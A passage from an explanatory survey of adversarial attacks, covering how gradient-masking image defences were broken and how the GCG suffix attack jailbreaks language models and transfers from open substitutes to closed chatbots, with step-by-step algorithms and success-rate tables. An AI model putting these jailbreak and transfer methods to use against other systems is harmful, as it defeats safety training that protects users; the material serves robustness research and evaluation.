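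Buckman and colleagues had tested the encoding with their own white-box attack, designed for the discrete code. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under that attack. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that limit and to 0% at the full limit.

The inventors got their best result, 80% accuracy, by combining the encoding with adversarial training on their own attack. There was already a sign of trouble in their evaluation, where examples transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding cut accuracy to 67%, even though they were made without the target's gradient. BPDA cut it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because training against a weak attack had not prepared it for a strong one.

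An attacker without the weights can also beat the same network. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, trained four substitute models on the network's logits for noisy copies of the test images, and fooled it on all 100 images they tried. Their changes to the images were larger, though, with an average Euclidean size of 2.79. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.031 gives a Euclidean size of only about 1.7.

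### Stochastic gradients: random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues proposed resizing each 299 by 299 pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then placing it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns. The gradient for one pattern may be of little use against another, and the attacker can't know which pattern the classifier will draw next. Combined with an ensemble-trained network, the defence came second in the 2017 NIPS competition.

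The inventors' strongest attack optimized an image against a small fixed set of patterns. It left Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy on photographs the network had originally classified correctly. The inventors dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible".

It turned out to be cheap. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

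∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Here t is a random transformation, E is the average over all such transformations, and t₁ to tₙ are n random draws. At each step the attacker draws new patterns, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average, so the image can't become tailored to just a few patterns, as it had in the inventors' attack. With this method, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label all ten times it was run.

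Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) independently reached nearly the same result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using much smaller changes (at most 2/255). Accuracy was 36% after an attack on 21 fixed patterns and 1% after an attack that drew a new pattern at each step.

Attackers can combine EOT with BPDA when a defence is both random and non-differentiable. One such defence, image quilting, rebuilds a photograph from small patches of clean photographs. Guo and colleagues proposed it along with other image transformations, the best of which had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The combined attack reduced accuracy to zero.

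### Vanishing gradients: PixelDefend

PixelDefend uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is. Song and colleagues, who invented it, had observed that adversarial images tend to be improbable, so the defence searches near each input for a more probable image and classifies that instead. To differentiate through the search, an attacker has to treat it as a very deep network, in which the backward pass multiplies one factor per layer. Over a hundred layers, these factors can shrink the gradient by about 10⁻³⁰ if each is 0.5, or enlarge it by about 10³⁰ if each is 2. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using an ordinary classifier after the search, and considered an attack on the whole system impractical.

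Athalye and colleagues again used BPDA. They ran the search on the forward pass and replaced it with the identity function on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

Their third technique, reparameterization, removes the loop from the calculation altogether. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the clean-up step g leaves alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z, so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

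The attacker then searches over z instead of over images, and the gradient only has to pass through h and the classifier.

The paper demonstrates this on Defense-GAN, a similar defence for handwritten digits. Defense-GAN replaces each input x with the nearest image that a generator G can produce from a list of numbers z. The generator itself can therefore serve as h, and the attacker minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

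where ℓ is small when the classifier errs and c sets the balance between the two aims. The search found an adversarial digit every time, with an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass these digits on unchanged. The real one finds the nearest image by an imprecise search that shifts the digits slightly, and this was enough to spoil the attack. BPDA did better but still left 55% accuracy.

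Hashemi and colleagues later used examples built on a substitute model to fool their own copy of Defense-GAN on all 100 digits they tried. The average Euclidean change was 3.23, below the limit in the BPDA test, which corresponds to about 3.9 on the same scale. The remaining 55% may therefore reflect the weakness of BPDA more than the strength of the defence.

Similar doubts apply to newer defences that clean images with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that exact gradients through all these steps take so much time and memory that attackers treat the steps as the identity function when computing gradients. For one such defence, from Nie and colleagues (2022), *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) lists 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with EOT, while *TARO* (2026) lists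 51.25% under projected gradient descent with EOT. The settings are not identical, since accuracy without an attack also differs by about two points, but a gap of 30 points suggests that a crude approximation of the gradient can hide errors much as a masked gradient does.

Some researchers count the extra computation an attack needs as a defence in itself. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) concedes that much of the classifier's resistance to white-box attacks comes from an optimization loop that weakens the gradient. It still treats this as a practical barrier, because the loop forces attackers to use methods that need more computation. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected this argument, writing that robustness has not increased if an adversarial image takes ten seconds to find instead of one. That seems right for an attacker who needs only a few images, but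 the extra time might matter to one who needs millions.

### The nine ICLR defences

These examples come from a survey of papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Athalye and colleagues examined all nine accepted papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially, within the distortion limits each paper had set.

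| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
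| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Iterative adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures for thermometer encoding, image transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence alone, though their inventors also suggested adding adversarial training. PixelDefend combined with adversarial training was no more robust than adversarial training alone. Rows with different images are not comparable, because digits are much easier to defend than photographs.

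Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed. Including it here is slightly unfair, because its inventors offered it as a way of studying adversarial examples, not as a defence. Athalye and colleagues also didn't need to rebuild a gradient to defeat the detector based on it. They ignored the detector and generated images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, and the detector passed 97% of them as normal.

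### Iterative adversarial training

The defence with 47% is the adversarial training of Aleksander Mądry and colleagues. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimize the average loss on the worst permitted change δ to each training image:

θ* = arg min E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images perturbed to maximise the loss, using several steps of projected gradient descent to approximate that maximum. One-step training has the same aim, but networks trained that way had learned gradients that made the single step ineffective. Athalye and colleagues attacked the multi-step defence and found adversarial images for about half of the test set. But they could not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and they saw no sign of obfuscated gradients.

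Cascade adversarial training also survived the attacks, but it kept only 15% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

Iterative training against small changes to every pixel gives a network little protection from other kinds of change, and the method was hard to apply to a data set as large as ImageNet. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

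### Checking with attacks that use no gradient

To use BPDA or EOT, an attacker must correctly identify what is wrong with the gradient, which is unnecessary for an attack that doesn't use the gradient. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a gradient-free attack to estimate what they called obscurity, the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack reaches. Nobody can compute the true worst case for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity.

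Their attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), repeats these steps:

1. Draw a list v of random signs, +1 or −1, one for each number in the image.
2. Query the model at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance, and compute g = v · (f(x + δv) − f(x − δv)) / 2δ, where f is the attacker's loss.
3. Average g over many draws of v, take a step that lowers the loss, and pull the image back within the limit if necessary.

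SPSA makes a very rough estimate of the whole gradient from each pair of queries, whereas the textbook method needs a separate query for every number in the image. SPSA also compares points a measurable distance apart, so a flat patch or sharp bump in the loss near the image is less likely to distort the estimate.

Compressing each photograph as a JPEG before classification had kept 15% accuracy against transferred examples, but SPSA reduced this to zero. PixelDefend had kept 75% accuracy under its inventors' strongest attack, and SPSA cut this to 10%, close to the 9% left by BPDA. Uesato and colleagues used a different version of PixelDefend, so the match is partly luck, but two such different attacks would be unlikely to agree so closely if much real robustness remained.

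On an iteratively trained network, SPSA was a weaker attack than projected gradient descent, leaving accuracy at 51% rather than 47%. Only 0.2% of images were misclassified under SPSA but not under projected gradient descent. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also reported higher accuracy under SPSA for another adversarially trained model, at 64.9% compared with 61.1% under the gradient attack.

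In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a test for masking, but warn that they often fail on randomized models. Attacks that rely on confidence scores also fail when the defence returns only a label.

A later defence, k-Winners-Take-All, broke the gradient on purpose. It replaced the usual activation function in each layer with one that keeps the largest outputs (10% of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with jumps between them. Its inventors reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, and were reassured that transfer attacks failed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues averaged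 the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each step. This smoothed out the plateaus, and accuracy fell to 0% and 0.16% respectively. They also pointed out that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so surviving one is weak evidence for a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

That defence was one of 13 that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The inventors of nearly all 13 had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but a frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence. For example, one detector flagged images whose scores change unusually when noise is added. Its inventors had tried EOT with little success, because their attack still aimed for high confidence, which the detector could recognize. Tramèr and colleagues aimed for the scores of a normal image from another class and averaged over the noise, and the detector flagged none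 of the resulting images.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of result that suggest a masked gradient:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack has more chances to improve the image. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Someone with the weights can run any black-box attack and has the gradient besides, so the extra information should never hurt.
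- **An attack with no limit on distortion sometimes fails.** Without a limit, the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can label that correctly for all of them.
- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed.** A useful gradient should lead to such errors sooner than trying 100,000 or more random points.
- **A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate.** Every image allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one.

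Each sign means that the attack missed an error the evaluator knows or expects to exist. The signs therefore show that an attack is weak, but their absence doesn't prove that it is strong. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Carlini and colleagues built a longer checklist around the same tests and described its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient".

Many designers nevertheless treated the list as a test that could rule out gradient masking. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), for instance, reports that white-box attacks beat black-box ones and iterative attacks beat one-step ones on its models, and concludes that these trends "indicate the absence of gradient masking". That conclusion does not follow from the trends, though it may well be true, since the models were adversarially trained and were also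 tested against stronger attacks.

*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal outputs and learns during training how much to add. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without it on 100 ImageNet classes. The figures below are for one version, with changes of up to 4/255.

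| Attack | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 61.72% | 71.24% |
| Ten gradient steps | 50.94% | 60.60% |
| Ten steps, each averaged over 25 draws | – | 44.50% |

The noise appears to add about ten points of accuracy, but once the attacker averages it out, the noisy networks are six points less accurate than the noise-free ones. All 16 noisy networks in the study did worse than their noise-free counterparts under the averaged iterative attack. The table also suggests that the signs of masking did not appear because the noise weakened one-step and iterative attacks by about the same amount, so the iterative attack remained the stronger of the two, as it should be without masking. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, though they expect that some masking would still go undetected.

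### Measuring the masking itself

Gomes looked for a way to measure how badly a gradient is masked. One of his two best candidates is the cosine similarity between the change made by a single gradient step and the change made by an iterative attack. The other is the similarity between successive stages of the iterative attack, which is low when the attack keeps changing direction. Both are quick to compute and need no attack designed for the specific defence. The table gives the first measure alongside accuracy under a single-step attack and under AutoAttack, a standard package of several gradient attacks and one gradient-free search.

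| Classifier | Similarity | One step | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 43.0% | 0.0% |
| One-step adversarial training (16/255) | 0.07 | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative adversarial training (8/255) | 0.72 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.45 | 76.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 71.5% | 39.0% |

Gomes already suspected two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, of masking because their accuracy drops so far under AutoAttack. Most of the other published defences he tested scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The measure distinguishes the two suspected defences, but an undefended network scores almost the same as the most heavily masked one, so the measure is informative only for a model that already appears robust. Gomes adds that scores depend on the network's architecture, so each design needs its own benchmark.

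Other researchers check whether the gradient is correct. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the slope between pairs of nearby points and finds only small differences for its own defence. This test would expose a shattered gradient, but a network trained on one-step attacks could pass it, because its gradient is misleading only further from the image. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaces the gradient with random noise. For one defence based on image compression, the attack worked about as well with noise as with the gradient, which suggests that the gradient contained almost no useful information.

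*Auto-ART* (2026) automates the search for gradient masking with three signals and reports masking when at least two of them exceed a threshold. The signals are a large average gradient, a large difference between white-box and black-box results, and a gradient that is sensitive to noise. The paper set the gradient threshold to catch at least 92% of 12 known cases, and the method could perform worse on unfamiliar defences. Defensive distillation would not trigger the first signal, because its gradients were close to zero.

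Masking can also mislead methods that run no attack, such as CLEVER, a score meant to estimate the smallest change that could fool a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that the score is too high when the network's function has staircase-like steps or runs into numerical problems.

Perhaps the most useful idea is to test the attack on a problem with a known answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) keeps the defended network but retrains its last layer so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial image within the limit. An attack that can't find those images is too weak to support a claim about the original network. The test would have flagged 11 of 13 flawed evaluations. The two it missed used a sound attack with the wrong settings. The test can also be too strict, since four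 attacks that greatly reduced their targets' claimed robustness still failed it.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere attracted attention because it seemed robust without adversarial training. It makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and collects predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions by rescaling the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then taking each class's third-highest score across the layers.

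Its inventors, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, had two good reasons for confidence. The defence did well under AutoAttack, and when they started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", they got a cat-like picture. This normally happens only with robust models, so it suggested that the gradient was meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first plotted the loss around an image in two directions, one towards an adversarial example and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of tall spikes. When they fixed the random choices, it became much smoother but still had a dip where an attack could get stuck. Averaging over many random draws also revealed a broad slope, though small spikes remained. They then ran the test with the retrained last layer, and the original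 attack passed only 60% of the time.

Their own attack added known techniques one at a time. The table shows accuracy on 100 images from each data set, with changes of up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
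| Built on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the images improved the CIFAR-10 attack more than any other single change. Unlike BPDA, this changes the forward pass as well as the backward pass. It works here because the two versions of the network are similar enough for images built on one to fool the other. Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image brought the final figures down to 10.9% and 13.6%, so the defence has a little robustness, but far less than AutoAttack had indicated. The cat-like pictures were also real, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can have gradients that make sense to a person without being robust.

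The first version of their report overstated the defence's weakness because of a bug, which Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured the distortion limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times what the defence allowed. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and evaluated them with a separate script.

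## 2023: Closed language models and prompts transferred from open ones

Designers of image defences had to add a step to a classifier to break its gradient. Language models seemed to have similar protection without an added step, because people can only type whole words and symbols into them. In early 2023, automatic attacks on chatbots mostly failed even when the attacker had the weights, and the companies behind the leading chatbots kept their weights secret. Before the end of July, researchers had overcome both obstacles, though later studies disagree about how reliably an attacker can succeed without the weights.

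### Why text resists the gradient

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The open models Llama and Vicuna have vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. The loss changes smoothly with the embeddings, so its gradient with respect to them is accurate. Zou, Wang and colleagues write in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacking a model by adjusting its embeddings is "relatively trivial". But the adjusted embeddings usually match no token, and chatbot users can only enter text.

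To stay within the vocabulary, an attacker has to replace whole tokens. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, but swapping a token changes the embedding a lot, so the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the swap's effect. Thermometer encoding caused a similar problem for attacks on images, but with text the problem arises without a defender tampering with the gradient.

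*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two of the best attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, by letting them change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make a model reply with a chosen toxic phrase. On GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA succeeded up to 84% of the time and GBDA up to 16%. On Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers had trained it to avoid toxic replies, ARCA succeeded up to 8% of the time and GBDA up to 1%. The chat format also made the attacks harder, because the chat software inserts a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn. The attacker therefore doesn't control the tokens just before the reply, although ARCA's designers had assumed that the attacker would.

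The attacks may have failed on Vicuna because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions, as other researchers had done for image classifiers by retraining the last layer. They placed up to a million token sequences in front of phrases from Wikipedia, ran GPT-2 on each combination and noted any very rare next token. An attack passed the test if it found a sequence that produced the same rare token. ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they still passed only 30.6% and 9.5%, so their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe.

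The same researchers then attacked chatbots that accept pictures. Pixels can change by small amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the reply back to the image. The attack made all four systems they tested produce the toxic text every time. One of them, Mini GPT-4, passes its image data to an unmodified copy of Vicuna. The attackers could alter the picture without limit, which gave them more freedom than 30 tokens would. Still, the result showed that Vicuna's safety training failed on some inputs. Carlini and his co-authors conjectured that a better search would find such inputs in text too.

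### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

About a month later, Zou and colleagues, who included Carlini and Nasr, published a better search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a suffix to the user's request and adjusts it until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The loss is

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(x*ₙ₊₁, …, x*ₙ₊ₕ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the whole prompt, including the suffix. The opening of a compliant reply is x*, which is h tokens long, and p is the probability that the model assigns to it. A model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The opening also restates the request, because a search that aimed only for a word of agreement might find a suffix that changes the subject to something the model would agree to anyway, such as telling a joke.

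To get a gradient for tokens, GCG represents each one as a one-hot vector. This is a list with an entry for every token in the vocabulary, which is 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The embedding depends on this list, so software can compute how the loss changes with each entry. If gᵥ is the derivative for token v, replacing token u by token v should change the loss by about

ΔL ≈ gᵥ − gᵤ

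The algorithm uses this estimate only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Run the model once forwards and once backwards to get the derivatives at all 20 positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives.
4. Pick 512 swaps at random from the shortlists, run the model on each resulting prompt and compute its actual loss.
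5. Keep the prompt with the lowest loss and go back to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

Suppose the loss is 2.0 and the derivatives are 0.1 for the current token, −0.9 for token B and −0.4 for token C. The estimated loss is 2.0 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.0 with B and 1.5 with C, so B looks better. But when the attacker runs the model, the loss might be 2.3 with B and 1.4 with C. An attack that relied only on the gradient would choose B and make the prompt worse, whereas GCG chooses C.

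With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, each round has about 640,000 possible swaps. The attacker uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 and tests a tenth of them. A full search still requires 256,000 test runs. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated attacks on language models, puts the time at about 20 minutes per prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters.

Most of these ideas were already in use. AutoPrompt, from 2020, also shortlists tokens by gradient and then tests them, but it picks a single position and tests swaps only there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. PEZ and GBDA rely more on smooth optimization. PEZ adjusts embeddings and repeatedly rounds them to the nearest real tokens, while GBDA adjusts a probability distribution over the tokens at each position. Zou and colleagues compared all four methods on two open chatbots. One task required the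 model to output an exact harmful string, and the other required it only to comply with a harmful request in any words.

| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Any compliance, Vicuna-7B | Any compliance, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

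GCG's advantage is largest when the attack must make the model output an exact string. When any compliant response counted as success, AutoPrompt nearly matched it on Vicuna. The gap was wider when one suffix had to work on many requests: GCG succeeded on 84% of new requests to Llama-2, and AutoPrompt on 35%. An evaluator who had only PEZ and GBDA would have concluded that Llama-2 was almost perfectly safe, although all four methods had access to the same weights and gradient.

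### Secret weights and borrowed gradients

The second step of GCG requires the model's weights, so the owner of a language model has a security reason to withhold them, as well as any commercial one. Customers who use the model through a website or a programming interface (API) can get its outputs but can't compute its gradients. Withholding the weights keeps the gradients secret, but it isn't gradient masking in the strict sense.

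An attacker who can't access a closed model's gradient can use the gradient of a substitute, and doesn't need to train one because companies and universities have released many open chatbots. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls this a major vulnerability, since anyone can optimize a prompt on powerful open models and submit the same text to a proprietary one.

Zou and colleagues were the first to show this working on a large scale. They wanted a single suffix to work on many requests and models, so they added up the losses and gradients for 25 harmful requests. The search began with one request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the previous ones. Two runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B as substitutes, and a third added two versions of another open chatbot, Guanaco. They then tried the three suffixes on 388 new requests. The table gives the success rates on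 five closed models.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With the better suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| With the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
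| With all three suffixes joined | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with at least one of these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The bottom row allows four attempts at each request, one with each of the three separate suffixes and one with the joined suffix. The target's owner still sees very few queries, because the attacker does all the searching on other models. The scoring for PaLM-2 is more lenient. Its replies varied at random, so the researchers sampled eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. On Claude 2, the whole set of suffixes worked for only about 8 of the 388 requests.

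Joining the suffixes made the attack much more successful on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, which often failed to parse the long string and replied with a request for clarification. During the run on four models, transfer to closed models improved for roughly the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models did not rise again. The suffix was apparently adapting to peculiarities of the open models. The requests that failed on GPT-3.5 were not especially well protected, since nearly all of them succeeded after one author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each.

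### Did Vicuna work because it had learned from ChatGPT?

Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT, which at the time ran on GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested that this made Vicuna an unusually good substitute, since attacks on image classifiers often transfer well between a model and another trained on its outputs. The bottom row of the table fits this explanation, because those attacks succeeded much more often on GPT-3.5 than on the other models. The row for the Vicuna suffix fits less well, because that suffix worked equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and almost as often on Google's PaLM-2, although taking eight samples per prompt raised the PaLM-2 figure.

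The paper proposed testing the idea by training similar imitations of other closed models. Some of its suffixes were optimized on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs, and those suffixes transferred better on average than suffixes from other sources. But that average covers several closed models, so it doesn't show that imitating Claude helps particularly against Claude.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a more direct test on open models. They first needed a measure of how similarly two models represent text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal representations in each model, then calculated how far the two models' sets of neighbours overlapped:

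similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

G and G′ are the sets of all such neighbour pairs in the two models. Among 20 open models, no two models with high similarity had weak transfer, though some dissimilar models also had strong transfer.

The researchers then deliberately increased the similarity. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the student, on replies from the other, the target, to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would not forget its safety training. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In every comparison, GCG suffixes built on the trained students worked better on the targets than suffixes built on the untrained ones. The students had never seen the targets' replies to harmful requests, so an owner who watched only for such requests would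 not have noticed the preparation.

This is good evidence that imitation improves transfer, but the targets were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much imitation contributed to the result on GPT-3.5.

Similarity is also not the only factor. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined what transferable suffixes do inside a model. Earlier work had identified a refusal direction, which is the average of a model's internal activations on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If v is this direction, a is the activation for a harmful request and a′ is the activation for the same request with a suffix, then the push of the suffix is

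push = ⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨a′, v⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, so the push is large when the suffix moves the request a long way towards the harmless side. Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. Suffixes with a larger push transferred more often, while the new request's similarity to the one used to optimize the suffix made little difference. Suffixes also transferred better from a Llama model with stronger safety training to a Qwen model with weaker safety training than in the other direction. This may partly explain why suffixes from Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak, had so little effect on Claude 2.

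### Weak transfer in later studies

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) repeated the search with the same groups of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. It counted only the increase in harmful replies over the rate without a suffix, and identified harmful replies with a classifier instead of a list of refusal phrases. Some suffixes worked well on some models, but they did not transfer consistently. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, whose developers had trained them for safety on comparisons between better and worse replies. Choosing a source model that was hard to jailbreak did not help, since suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat failed even on the 13-billion-parameter version. The paper reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

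Their direct attacks were weak too. Suffixes that they optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat increased harmful replies from that model by only 4 percentage points on average, so there was little reason to expect them to work on other models. GCG's measured success rate varies considerably between studies. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 56% of single requests in the original paper and 31.8% in *HarmBench*, which uses different requests and a different judge.

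In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked each model with its own gradient, so their results don't measure transfer, although they are sometimes grouped with the evidence on it. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, GCG succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code, as judged by GPT-4o. They remark that transfer "remains weak" in current versions of GCG, but they did not test it. Their search used 20,000 test runs per attack, compared with 256,000 in the original.

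They attribute the low rate to the model's size, because the same attack had succeeded on 62.6% of the standard requests with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and on 39.9% with a 1-billion-parameter model. But the three models come from three developers with different training methods. *HarmBench* compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within the same families and found no relation between size and robustness, but large differences between families.

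The difference in size between a substitute and its target could still matter. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) found that transfer among versions of Vicuna worked best between models of similar size. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that images optimized on an open model of 7 billion parameters clearly failed to transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the attack, the share of test requests that drew harmful replies rose from 24% to 26% for GPT-5 and fell from 30% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper attributes the failure to the difference in size, but did not test a larger substitute for lack of computing power.

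Garbled suffixes may also transfer poorly between models, because they often contain fragments of readable instructions that the source model responds to but other models may not. In *Deciphering the Chaos*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) used an open language model to rewrite such suffixes as ordinary prose. With at most ten queries per request, the rewritten prompts succeeded on an average of 81.8% of requests across seven closed GPT and Claude 3 models. In one comparison, rewriting raised the success rate by 45.5 percentage points. It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the gradient, because the rewriting model may add its own persuasive ideas. The attack uses only open models to prepare its prompts, and filters that look for garbled text are less likely to stop them.

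More recent closed models are harder targets, but readable prompts can still transfer to them, even from a far smaller substitute model. *JailBound* (2026) uses formal logic to guide how it constructs prompts and prepares them on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Its average transfer success rate was 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% on GPT-5.1 and 47.5% on Gemini 3 Pro.

### What a failed transfer says about a closed model

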